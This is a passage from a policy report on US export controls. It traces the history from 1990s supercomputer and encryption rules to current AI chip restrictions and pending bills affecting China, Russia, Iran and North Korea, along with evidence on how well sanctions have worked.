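Some computers went to weapons laboratories. GAO reports that 17 reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally; McLoughlin and Fergusson put the number at 16. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 counts of violating export law and received the maximum fine, $8.5 million. The US government wanted the computers back, but after two years of negotiation Russia agreed only to move them to a new commercial computing center in the same town. In China, US officials reportedly found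 a Sun Microsystems computer at a military research institute in Changsha, which had bought it from a distributor in Hong Kong. The computer went back to the United States.

Inspections were of limited help because an official visiting a site could confirm that a computer was there, but not what it was used for. Staff at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that users could easily hide their work, and that verifying it would take intrusive searches by computer experts. China didn't allow inspections until it reportedly agreed to them in June 1998.

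Congress had already intervened through the defense act for fiscal 1998, which made exporters notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If Commerce, Defense, Energy or State objected within ten days, the sale needed a license. The act also required an inspection after every such sale, but the government soon could not keep up. By January 2002 about 700 inspections were outstanding, although some were for machines that no longer counted as advanced.

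AI chips raise the same difficulty. A data center can train a commercial chatbot and run military simulations on the same day, and an inspector who counts the servers can't tell which it is doing. Inspections can at least establish whether someone has moved the hardware, which matters if the main worry is diversion.

### Why the thresholds kept rising

Computers improved faster than the rules. After 1996, presidents raised the civilian limit for Tier 3 five times in under three years:

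| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The last limit was 27 times the first. The increases were hard to avoid because new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Under the original limits, a seller would have needed a license to send some ordinary office computers to a civilian buyer in Moscow or Beijing. The August 2000 change also removed the separate limit for military buyers, and in January 2001 Clinton merged the top two tiers.

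Higher limits couldn't stop buyers from linking slower machines together, which was the system's main weakness. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a second audit, called the system ineffective for this reason. Engineers had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when a single computer needed a license above 28,000. One Indian computing facility, which the Commerce Department had listed as a weapons proliferation risk, was advertising its own cluster design. But scientists at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told the auditors that clusters were harder to run than to build, because without a vendor's software the operators had to do much of the work by hand.

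In 1998, GAO found that Tier 3 countries could not readily buy computers faster than 2,000 MTOPS from non-American suppliers without restrictions. The controls still failed because buyers got around the limits with ordinary components.

Clinton said in January 2001 that he supported ending the computer controls, but the 1998 defense act kept them in place. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the act's computer provisions. The controls survived in a reduced form, and in 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the MTOPS measure. Its *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS overrated cheap processors, partly because it counted arithmetic on short numbers, which mattered little for scientific work.

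The new measure counted only 64-bit arithmetic. It multiplied a computer's speed by 0.9 if the computer had vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 if it didn't. Vector machines got the higher weight because they performed better on some important scientific and military applications. The new limit was 0.75 "weighted teraflops", a teraflop being a trillion operations per second, so a vector machine reached it at about 0.83 teraflops and other machines at 2.5.

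Neural networks run well on low-precision arithmetic, so TPP counts it, although BIS excluded it in 2006. BIS has had to decide more than once which calculations to count, and it may have to do so again if people change how they build AI.

The tiers show that an old list can stay in force long after its original purpose has gone. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped Tier 4 from the regulations in 2006 because other embargo rules already covered its members, but in December 2025 it still listed Tiers 1 and 3 for one license exception. Computers going to Tier 3 countries do not qualify for that exception. Israel and India remain in Tier 3 with China and Russia, while Haiti and Venezuela are in Tier 1 even though both are under US arms embargoes. BIS can move a country between tiers, though this takes effort. In 2006 it moved Bulgaria from Tier 3 to Tier 1, citing the country's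 improved export controls.

BIS has learned some lessons from these earlier controls, as its cluster totals and performance-density test show. Restricted hardware is also harder to replace than it was in 2000, when the processors in ordinary computers could do the same work as those in restricted ones. Leading AI chips are specialized, and linking many of them efficiently takes fast networking equipment. But as chips improve, any fixed threshold covers more ordinary products, and officials must either raise it or require licenses for those products.

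In the early 2000s, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses* already told exporters to expect closer scrutiny of universities and research institutions, especially where remote users would have full use of the computer over a network.

### Encryption and the short list of excluded states

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects both bank transfers and military orders. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of stronger forms of encryption.

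Encryption export rules came to depend on the buyer's business as well as its country. According to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Easy Guide to Encryption Export Controls*, medical organizations in approved countries could receive encryption of any strength to protect health data, under an exception that excluded drug manufacturers and military hospitals. Officials would generally approve licenses for medical organizations elsewhere, except those in Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria.

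In January 2000 the Clinton administration removed most of these distinctions. After a one-time government review, American companies could sell encryption of any strength to private buyers almost anywhere. They could also sell retail encryption products, such as those in consumer software, to foreign governments. The same seven countries remained off limits. The law firm WilmerHale's summary, *New Encryption Export Regulations May Be Changed Again Soon*, also lists Serbia and the Taliban-controlled parts of Afghanistan as excluded destinations. The Bureau of Export Administration (2000) loosened the rules again that October but kept the restrictions on the seven countries.

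Private companies in China and Russia could buy strong American encryption, while those in Iran and North Korea could not. For Chinese and Russian buyers, the main question became whether they counted as part of the government, because exporters still needed a license to sell non-retail products to governments. This could be hard to determine, and the Bureau of Export Administration's list of questions for exporters included one about a foreign company owned partly by an American firm and partly by a foreign government.

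Published source code made the excluded list much harder to enforce. A draft of the January rule from the Bureau of Export Administration (2000) let people post some encryption code online without prior review if they told the government where it was. They still could not "knowingly" export it to the seven countries, but someone who posts a file on a public website usually doesn't know who downloads it. The ban could therefore do little to stop a programmer in Iran from copying the code, though it could still stop an American company from signing a contract there.

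The closest parallel in AI to encryption software is a model whose developer has published its weights. Adding a country to a list does little to stop people there from downloading them. Unpublished weights are different because, while programmers in many countries could write strong encryption from published mathematics, training a leading AI model takes a great deal of computing power, and its developer can keep the weights secret. Chips also differ from encryption software because nobody can download them.

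Under the encryption rules, sellers gained access to most of the world, including China and Russia. They remained shut out of seven markets, but this lost them few sales because those markets were mostly closed to them already. A list that cuts off China would lose them far more sales, so the ease with which Washington kept Iran and North Korea on the encryption list is weak evidence of how long similar restrictions on China would last.

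### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement, a looser successor to CoCom, began work in 1996. Its 42 current participating states, which include Russia but not China, agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods and exchange information about sales.

Each government decides for itself whether to license a sale. McLoughlin and Fergusson point out that other members can't overturn the decision, and that one member can sell what another has refused to sell. The arrangement names no target countries. In its early years, members shared an informal concern about Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, but again not about China or Russia.

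Wassenaar is poorly suited to AI controls against the four states. Members change the control lists by consensus, so Russia could block a new entry for AI chips or model weights. If Russia accepted the entry, it could still license exports to Iran under its own law. China is not a member, so it has no vote, but it also has not committed to members that it will follow the lists, and it can supply its own chips and models to anyone.

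Wassenaar still has some use for computing controls. Its members, including Russia, agreed in December 2005 on the performance formula that BIS adopted the following year. Common technical definitions help companies and customs officers even when governments disagree about who may buy. But Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the controls that followed in 2022, have made agreement on such definitions much harder to reach.

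A narrower deal among the countries that make the equipment would avoid Russia's veto, and there is a precedent in computing. In 1984 the United States and Japan, which then made most of the world's supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries. The arrangement outlasted CoCom, but the two countries disagreed over the speed limit. In 1993 the United States raised it to 2,000 MTOPS without Japan's agreement. Japan protested and raised its own limit only to 1,500.

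## What is already forbidden, and what an AI list would add

Iran and North Korea face the strictest US export controls, as they did under the computer tiers of 1996. Russia shared a tier with China then, but after it invaded Ukraine in 2022 the United States began to treat it much more like Iran and North Korea. Exporters need a license to send an advanced AI chip to any of these three countries, and officials would almost certainly refuse one. Officials will consider applications to send China chips up to about the level of the H200.

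The AI chip bills in Congress would therefore change the law most for China. For Russia, North Korea and Iran, they would mainly make it harder for a president to offer chips in a negotiation.

| State | Advanced AI chips | AI services, such as a chatbot subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | License needed, presumption of denial | Banned unless exempt or licensed |
| North Korea | License needed, presumption of denial | Banned unless exempt or licensed |
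| Russia | License needed, policy of denial | Legal for most private customers, but not for sanctioned parties or for some business uses |
| China | Case-by-case review up to the H200 class for shipments from the United States, presumption of denial otherwise | Legal for most private customers |

### Iran and North Korea

The Treasury Department runs most of the Iran embargo. Its regulations forbid Americans to supply goods, technology or services to Iran, directly or through another country, and since 2012 they have also applied to foreign companies that Americans own or control. The ban on services matters for AI because a California company that sells a chatbot subscription to an engineer in Tehran is supplying a service, even though no chip or software leaves the United States. BIS also controls exports to Iran, but an exporter who has the Treasury's permission doesn't need a separate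 license from BIS.

A 2016 executive order bars Americans from exporting goods, services or technology to North Korea. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) separately require a license for almost everything except food and medicine. North Korea is also the only one of the four states under a UN ban that covers computing hardware in general. Resolution 2397, which the Security Council adopted unanimously in December 2017, bars all UN members from selling it industrial machinery and electrical equipment, defined by two chapters of the international customs code that include computers and chips. A Chinese company that sold a server to North Korea would therefore breach the resolution even if the server contained no American technology.

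### Russia

BIS imposed broad license requirements on Russia on February 24, 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, and extended them to the whole Commerce Control List that April. It reviews most applications under a policy of denial, with exceptions for purposes such as flight safety and humanitarian needs. Later rules added many ordinary industrial and consumer goods, which BIS listed by customs code because they were not on the control list.

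The Treasury has sanctioned Russia without imposing a complete embargo. It has frozen the assets of named banks, companies and people, and banned new American investment and certain services. In June 2024 it announced a ban on information technology consulting and design services for anyone in Russia. The ban also covers technical support and cloud services for software that companies use to manage their business or to design and manufacture products.

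An American firm would probably break this rule by customizing an AI model for a Russian manufacturer, but probably not by selling an ordinary chatbot account to a student in Moscow, as long as neither the student nor the student's bank was under sanctions.

### China and the H200 policy

The United States has no general embargo on China, and US law lets American companies sell chatbot subscriptions to most Chinese customers. The main restrictions cover hardware, military and intelligence users, and companies BIS has listed by name. The November 2026 rule on remote access extends the hardware controls to some data centers abroad.

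The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips sets several conditions for the easier review, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. An independent laboratory in the United States must test its performance and security before export, and the Chinese buyer must have procedures for complying with export law, including screening its own customers. The US government also takes 25 percent. JD Supra calls this a fee, while ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that President Trump has called it a tariff.

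The rule limits total shipments of each chip to half its US sales. Khawam calculates that this would still let China buy the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress in February that Nvidia "must live with" the conditions.

Fewer chips have been sold than the cap allows. After the December 2025 announcement, China's government told technology companies to pause their orders. It later approved some purchases, reportedly on condition that the buyers also bought Chinese chips. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter it reported in November 2026. By then it had stopped shipping them. US rules still permit the sales,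 so they could resume without a rule change.

### Exemptions for communication

Even the strictest embargoes allow some communication by ordinary people. For Iran, the most important exemption is a Treasury general license, a standing permission that anyone who meets its terms can use without applying. The Treasury issued the current version, General License D-2, in September 2022, during the protests that followed Mahsa Amini's death in custody, and wrote it into the permanent regulations in 2024.

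General License D-2 lets Americans provide Iranians with services that support communication over the internet. An earlier version covered only "personal" communications, but D-2, issued in 2022, removed that word. Its examples include chat, email, social media, video calls, online learning, automated translation and web maps, along with cloud services that support them. It also covers some consumer software and hardware, such as phones and laptops, but not advanced AI chips. Most services for the Iranian government remain forbidden, with an exception for free services that are open to the public.

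The license does not mention AI chatbots. A chatbot built into a messaging app or used for translation fits its terms well. Whether it covers a general chatbot is less certain, because the user exchanges messages with a machine rather than another person. But the license's list of examples is open-ended and already includes services that don't connect two people, such as web maps. A company in Tehran that used an American model to write commercial software would have a weaker case, since the work has little to do with communication.

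The Treasury could settle the matter by publishing guidance, as it has for other services. Until it does, a cautious company has reason not to serve Iran, and in 2025 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic listed Iran among the countries it served. The license is also easy to withdraw. In February 2025 President Trump ordered the Treasury to review any general license that gave Iran economic relief.

Treasury has a similar license for internet communication in Russia, but it matters less because most services there are legal anyway. Treasury has no equally broad license for North Korea.

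The second exemption is in a statute, so the Treasury can't withdraw it. Most US sanctions are imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict foreign transactions in an emergency. In 1988 Congress added the Berman amendment, which stops presidents from using the act to block trade in "informational materials" such as books, films and recordings. In 1994 Congress extended the exemption to material in any format, sent by any means. It applies to sanctions on all four countries, to the extent that they are imposed under the act.

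A book of chatbot answers would qualify for the exemption, but the case for a live chatbot is weaker. The Treasury's Iran regulations limit the exemption to material that already exists at the time of the transaction, and a chatbot writes its answers on request. The regulations also exclude software subject to the EAR. Developers who have posted a model's weights for anyone to download have a stronger case, because the EAR generally don't cover published software.

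Courts have sometimes read the exemption more broadly than the government has. In 2020 two federal judges blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, partly because of the Berman amendment. The government had argued that it was regulating business services, but the judges found that the restrictions would also cut off the videos and other material that users shared. An AI company could make a similar argument about a chatbot's answers, but its case would be weaker because the answers are its own product rather than material made by users.

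The Berman amendment limits only the president's emergency powers, so Congress could still forbid American companies to offer chatbots in a listed country, though the companies might challenge the law under the First Amendment. A list that covered AI models could therefore take away access that the present exemptions protect. The chip bills would not, since they deal with hardware and computing power.

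### The SAFE CHIPS and GAIN AI Acts

The SAFE CHIPS Act would order the Commerce Department to stop licensing exports of the most powerful chips to the four states for at least 30 months. Bloomberg Law's *Senators Seek to Block Nvidia From Selling Top AI Chips to China* (2025) reports that the freeze would apply to any processor more powerful than those the government had already approved for these states. When senators introduced the bill on December 4, 2025, the freeze would have covered the H200. Four days later, Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales.

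The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China and other countries of concern. The Senate passed it as part of its fiscal 2026 defense bill, but negotiators dropped it after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it. At a hearing in December 2026, Senator Jim Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million fighting the measure (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

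### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The AI OVERWATCH Act divides AI chips into two categories. BIS could license "covered" chips after notifying Congress, but would have to refuse every application for "restricted" ones. The U.S. Senate text of April 2026 defines them as follows:

| Category | Which data center chips it includes |
|---|---|
| Covered | Chips in export classes 3A090 and 4A090, and close equivalents |
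| | TPP of 4,800 or more |
| | TPP of 2,400 or more, with a performance density of 1.6 or more |
| | TPP of 1,600 or more, with a performance density of 3.2 or more |
| | Memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second, interconnect bandwidth of 1,100, or 1,700 for the two together |
| Restricted | TPP of 21,000 or more |
| | TPP of 1,600 or more, with a performance density of 21 or more |
| | Any chip first marketed after January 1, 2026 that meets one of the TPP tests for covered chips |

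Interconnect bandwidth is the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Neither category covers ordinary central processors or chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers.

Nvidia's B200 is from Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. According to Nvidia's published specifications, it performs about 4,500 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 4,500 × 8, or 36,000.

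| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Covered, because of its memory |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Covered |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Restricted |

The H200 is fairly close to the restricted category. Its processor measures about 814 square millimeters, which gives a performance density of 19.4, against a limit of 21.

The marketing date would stop Nvidia from designing a new chip to fall just below the limits, as Nvidia did with the H20. A chip with half the B200's performance would have a TPP of 18,000, below the 21,000 limit, but if Nvidia first marketed it in 2027, BIS would still have to refuse every license. The H200 passes the date test only because it is older.

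Under the Senate text, all existing licenses for covered chips to countries of concern would end on the day the bill became law. BIS would then have to deny every new application within one business day. This freeze would last until 14 days after the administration sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The text sets no deadline for the strategy, so the administration could shorten or prolong the freeze by choosing when to send it.

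After the freeze, BIS could license covered chips again, one application at a time. It would have to send Congress each application and proposed license at least 30 days before approving it, or 60 days during the summer. It would also have to certify several things about the sale:

- The buyer has not supported the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern, and will not do so.
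- The sale will not reduce the supply of chips to American customers, which was also the aim of the GAIN AI Act.
- The sale will not harm the US lead over the buyer's country in total installed computing power.
- The sale will not harm US national security.

These certifications could restrict H200 sales more than the notice period would. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, is on a Defense Department list of Chinese military companies, so BIS would struggle to certify it as a buyer. A large sale to any Chinese company would also narrow the US lead in computing power at least slightly. BIS could argue that a small change does no harm, but it would have to give Congress the supporting analysis.

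Congress would have less power to stop a sale that BIS had certified. The version that a House committee passed 42 to 2 in January let Congress block a sale through a joint resolution. Khawam explains that this procedure was copied from the law on arms sales, under which members have introduced about 300 such resolutions since the 1970s without ever stopping a sale. A president can veto a joint resolution, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override the veto. The Senate's April text keeps the waiting period but has no special procedure for a resolution.

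Congress has had more influence over arms sales through informal talks. The State Department tells the relevant committees about a sale before it gives formal notice, and usually holds off if a senior member objects. The Commerce Department might do the same for chips, but the bill does not require it.

### The Chip Security and MATCH Acts

The Chip Security Act targets smuggling. According to Faisal, it would make the Commerce Department require companies to track the advanced AI chips they ship abroad, by following each chip's location or checking inventories. Most of the burden would fall on buyers in countries that may legally receive the chips, such as Malaysia, because smugglers can divert them from there. Nvidia announced on November 30 that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track its processors for government audits.

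The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, giving their governments 150 days to align their controls with American ones. Negotiators replaced a proposed ban on ASML maintaining restricted machines in China with a requirement that it get US permission. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the bill would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can now buy (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

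### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

All three bills are now in the annual defense bill. The House passed its version 216 to 212 in July, with most Democrats opposed because of the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version a week earlier for the same reason. House Republicans also planned to attach a voter identification bill, and Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent him that bill.

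The chip measures had wider support. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott approved their inclusion, the last approval the sponsors needed. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on December 8. The House Rules Committee was to take it up the next day, before final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), which relays a *South China Morning Post* report. The bill was not yet law on December 9.

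The bill's ban on the most powerful chips now has a time limit. The Office of Senator Jim Banks posted a report in July that senators had shortened the ban from two years to 18 months, and McGuire gave the same figure for the December text. If the bill becomes law in December 2026, the ban would last until about June 2028. The SAFE CHIPS Act's 30-month freeze would have ended at almost the same time if Congress had passed the act when senators introduced it.

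The negotiated text also gives Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips and requires the Commerce Department to control remote access. News reports don't make clear whether the text still ends existing licenses immediately or freezes new ones.

### The effect on each country

For China, the bill would turn a policy that BIS can change quickly into a law that the president can't waive. BIS already refuses Blackwell exports by default, but it also refused H200 exports until Trump changed his mind. After meeting Xi Jinping in October 2025, Trump said they had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips, though not of Blackwells. Under the bill, he could not offer Blackwells at a later meeting while the ban lasted.

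The immediate loss of sales would be small because Nvidia has already stopped shipping the H200 and told investors to expect no revenue from China. The MATCH Act might cost foreign companies more. ASML, for example, expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China. China is the only one of the four states with a large advanced chip industry, so equipment controls would have little effect on the other three.

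For Russia, the bill would change almost nothing while the present controls last. It would matter if a president wanted to relax them as part of a settlement in Ukraine. BIS can currently relax them by publishing a rule. Under the bill, the president could still lift controls on aircraft parts or oil equipment, but could not approve sales of Blackwell chips during the ban. An H200 sale would require BIS to certify that the Russian buyer would never support Russia's military.

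Congress has limited presidents in this way before. A 2017 law requires them to give Congress 30 days' notice before lifting certain sanctions on Russia, or 60 days' notice if they give it between July 10 and September 7. AI OVERWATCH uses the same periods and dates. The 2017 law is mainly about sanctions, so it doesn't clearly cover BIS licenses for chips.

A president can use export licenses in a negotiation even while an embargo stays in force, as happened with Iran. As part of the 2015 nuclear agreement, the Obama administration agreed to license sales of passenger aircraft to Iran, and in 2016 it issued licenses to Boeing and Airbus. The Trump administration revoked them in 2018, after leaving the agreement. Existing laws restrict technology exports to Iran but leave presidents some power to waive the restrictions or issue licenses. AI OVERWATCH would remove that power for the most advanced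 chips while the ban lasted.

The ban would mostly bind Trump, whose term runs until January 2029. Unless Congress renewed the ban, the next president would be bound only by the parts of the law that outlasted it, such as the notice period.

An AI list would change the least for North Korea. Even if a US president wanted to sell it AI chips, the sale would breach UN Security Council Resolution 2397 unless the Council first changed the resolution or granted an exemption.

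## What controls on Russia, Iran and North Korea have achieved

Russia, Iran and North Korea still obtain Western electronics banned under export controls, but the controls have had effects. Since 2022 Russia has imported fewer of the parts its weapons makers need most and paid much more for many of them. The evidence on Iran and North Korea is poorer, and much of it comes from investigators who take apart missiles and drones.

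An export control may stop a country from getting an item, raise the price it pays, or limit the quantity it gets. How much each effect matters depends on the buyer. A drone maker needs only a few cheap chips for each drone and can pay several times the normal price, so little short of a complete cutoff would shut its factory. A company that wants to train a leading AI model needs many thousands of expensive chips, so a limit on quantity can stop it even if smugglers bring in some.

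### The 2022 coalition and its priority list

Eleven other governments or blocs joined the United States in restricting exports to Russia: the European Union, Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan. Together they produce most of the world's advanced chips and the machines needed to make them. China, India, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates did not join.

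The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan share a Common High Priority (CHP) list of 50 types of goods that matter most to Russian weapons production. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) describes its six tiers. Integrated circuits are in the first tier because Russia makes few of its own and only a limited number of companies elsewhere can supply them. The other tiers cover radio and navigation parts, other electronic components, bearings and optics, equipment for making and testing electronics, and computer-controlled machine tools. Many goods on the list are ordinary commercial products with many sellers, so they are harder to control than AI chips.

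### How far Russia's imports fell

Direct sales from the coalition to Russia fell sharply. *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia* (Ito, 2026) compared EU exports of about 5,200 products to some 230 destinations from 2019 to 2024. The embargoes cut EU exports of high-priority goods to Russia by 93 percent, and of all sanctioned goods by 73 percent. But extra sales to Russia from China, India, Turkey and the countries around the Caspian Sea offset about half of the fall in EU exports in 2022 and almost all of the further fall in 2023.

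*Trade sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) measures the effects on Russian companies using customs records, company accounts, rail shipments and government contracts. Imports of the banned goods from the sanctioning countries fell by 55 percent, or 62 percent according to a summary published with the paper. Imports of the same products from all countries were still down 27 percent through 2023. Firms that had relied on the banned imports produced 14 percent less, and their competitors didn't make up the difference. Firms in the military supply chain suffered similar losses.

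Estimates for the high-priority list alone are further apart. Risinger and Hilgenstock, of the KSE Institute, a think tank in Kyiv, find that Russia's imports of these goods fell by more than half in value for an extended period. Russia no longer publishes detailed trade data, so they rely on what its suppliers report. An earlier study from the same institute, *Challenges of export controls enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2024), used records of individual Russian transactions and found that imports of battlefield goods in 2023 were only 10 percent below their level before the sanctions.

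Suppliers that fear US penalties have reason to hide their sales to Russia. In the tracker's first edition, Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) acknowledge that their method undercounts evasion and that China and Hong Kong seem to be two important sources of the undercount. Some of the apparent fall of more than half therefore probably reflects unreported trade.

Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) calculate in *Working Around Sanctions* that countries outside the coalition fully replaced a third of sanctioned products, but two thirds of "strategic" ones. Computer-controlled machine tools and their parts were the only tier of the priority list in which Russia's imports increased.

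Russia found chips harder to replace. Before the war it bought most of its integrated circuits from the Netherlands. It seems to have stockpiled them ahead of the invasion, since imports from there jumped from about $20 million a month to $63 million in December 2021. Hong Kong later became the main source, but its monthly sales were far below what the Netherlands had sold.

### What Russia pays

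Sellers in countries that had imposed no sanctions raised their prices too. Korhonen and Simola (2025), in *From sanctions to price surges*, compared the unit prices of goods that other countries sold to Russia before and after the invasion. The price of sanctioned goods from China rose 87 percent between 2021 and 2024. Press accounts of the study compare this with a figure of 9 percent but disagree about what that figure measures. Ma (2025), in *Despite their 'no limits' friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup*, applies it to sanctioned goods that Russia bought from other countries, while The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025) applies it to similar Chinese goods sold elsewhere.

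Because of these increases, import values can hide a shortage. Ma reports that Chinese exports of ball bearings to Russia rose 76 percent in value from 2021 to 2024 while the quantity fell 13 percent, so the average price about doubled. Russian buyers paid 2.2 times as much for chips from the American company Analog Devices in 2023 as in 2021, and 2.6 times as much for chips from Texas Instruments, another American company, according to figures from Bilousova and colleagues cited by the credit insurer Atradius.

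Risinger and Hilgenstock found that in 2025 Russia paid China about four times as much for high-priority goods as China's other customers did. Across all suppliers, however, Russia paid less than 50 percent above world prices for most of the war. The average was lower because Russia paid non-Chinese suppliers little or no premium for some of the most valuable types of goods. The controls can't explain all of the Chinese mark-up. Russia was already paying more than China's other customers in 2021, perhaps because it ordered better parts or smaller quantities.

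Higher prices limit how many chips a buyer with a fixed budget can get. If the price doubles, a Russian company with $100 million to spend gets half as many. Higher prices don't limit a missile program in this way if the state will fund it at almost any cost.

### Routes through third countries

How easily a country can get around a trade ban depends on the product. Russia's seaborne crude oil sales to the coalition fell by about 91 percent in the year after the EU embargo and price cap, but other buyers took nearly all of the lost volume. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026), which gives these figures, assumes that specialized inputs are much harder to redirect, with 50 to 80 percent of the lost trade never recovered, though it did not estimate that range directly. AI chips are closer to specialized inputs than to oil.

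Hong Kong sells Russia many chips that probably came from coalition companies. The KSE Institute estimates that the United Arab Emirates supplied about 5 percent of Russia's high-priority imports in 2023. The country's current share is unknown because it doesn't publish detailed trade figures. Kazakhstan had not reported detailed trade figures since February 2024.

Russia's neighbors can re-export foreign goods to it or sell it their own. To distinguish the two, Ito checked whether countries that bought more of a product from the EU also sold more of it to Russia. He found only limited evidence of re-export. The sanctions increased sales of sanctioned goods to Russia from the Caspian countries he studied by 63 percent, and some of these goods appear to have come from the EU. Turkey also sold Russia more, but its own purchases from the EU did not rise unusually. Risinger and Hilgenstock also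 see little sign of large-scale diversion through Russia's customs union with Kazakhstan, Belarus and others, although exports of network equipment to those countries did rise.

US pressure on banks has closed some routes quickly. In 2023, India sold Russia between $1 million and $10 million a month of goods in the tier that includes electronic components and navigation equipment. Sales reached $137 million in August 2024. The US Treasury had reportedly written to India's banking association in July, warning of penalties for banks that handled such trade, and by September sales were down to $7 million. In *The Limited Effectiveness of Sanctions on Russia*, Funke and Wende (2025) use a model of trade among three economies and find that penalties on third-country companies impede Russia's imports of critical technology, though they are skeptical of the sanctions as a whole.

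### Iran's drones

Ukraine has recovered many Iranian drones that Russia fired at it. Conflict Armament Research, a British organization that traces weapons, examined several in 2022 and found that 82 percent of the components it documented came from companies based in the United States. CNN reported in January 2023 that Ukrainian intelligence had attributed 40 of 52 components from one Shahed-136 drone to American companies.

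The brand on a chip identifies its maker but not the company that sold it to Iran. Most of these parts were commercial electronics that pass through several distributors. In December 2024, US prosecutors charged two men with conspiring to supply American electronics to an Iranian company through a front company in Switzerland. Prosecutors said the Iranian company had made the navigation system of a drone that killed three American soldiers in Jordan in January 2024.

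The controls did not stop Iran from building drones in large numbers. It is harder to tell whether they made the drones more expensive or reduced the number built. Economists can compare Russia's trade before and after February 2022, but restrictions on Iran have built up since 1979, with no equally clear starting point.

### North Korea's missiles

A United Nations Panel of Experts investigated North Korea and published 20 reports between 2010 and 2024. Its final report examined North Korean arms shipments to Russia and 58 suspected cyberattacks from 2017 to 2023 that may have brought in about $3 billion. Russia vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate in March 2024, and the mandate expired the next month.

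Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, then set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its first report, *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), describes Russia supplying North Korea with air defense systems and far more refined oil than the UN allows. The second found that North Korean hackers stole at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, and that the country used cryptocurrency to trade raw materials and weapons (Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*). The team's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (September 2026) covers workers sent abroad to earn money.

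The best physical evidence is a North Korean missile that Russia fired at the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv on January 2, 2024. Conflict Armament Research's *North Korean missile relies on recent electronic components* (2024) reports more than 290 foreign electronic components in the wreckage. Three quarters were linked to US companies and 16 percent to European ones, according to SpaceWar (2024). Date codes showed that more than three quarters of the parts were made between 2021 and 2023, according to Arab News. North Korea therefore obtained new parts, built the missile and delivered it to Russia within about three years, despite one of the strictest embargoes in the world.

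North Korea's nuclear program has grown too. The UN first imposed nuclear sanctions on the country in 2006, and in April 2026 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency put its arsenal at "a few dozen" warheads, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The program might have grown faster without sanctions, but nobody has the trade data to test this.

Investigators can tell from a wreck that a part got through, but not how many similar parts customs officers stopped or what North Korea paid. The monitoring team has no Chinese or Russian members, relies heavily on intelligence from its member governments, and says it cannot independently verify everything in the media reports it uses. The amount of ammunition that Russian ships collected from North Korea is also uncertain. One member government put it at up to 9 million rounds in 2024 alone. The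 Open Source Centre, a research group, estimated 4.2 to 5.8 million from August 2023 to March 2025, although it counted fewer types of ammunition.

### AI chips sent to Russia and Iran

The best-documented shipment of AI hardware to Russia went through India. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that an Indian pharmaceutical company had exported 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers to Russia between April and August, for about $300 million. Each server holds eight AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, so Russia received 8,888 chips if every server was full.

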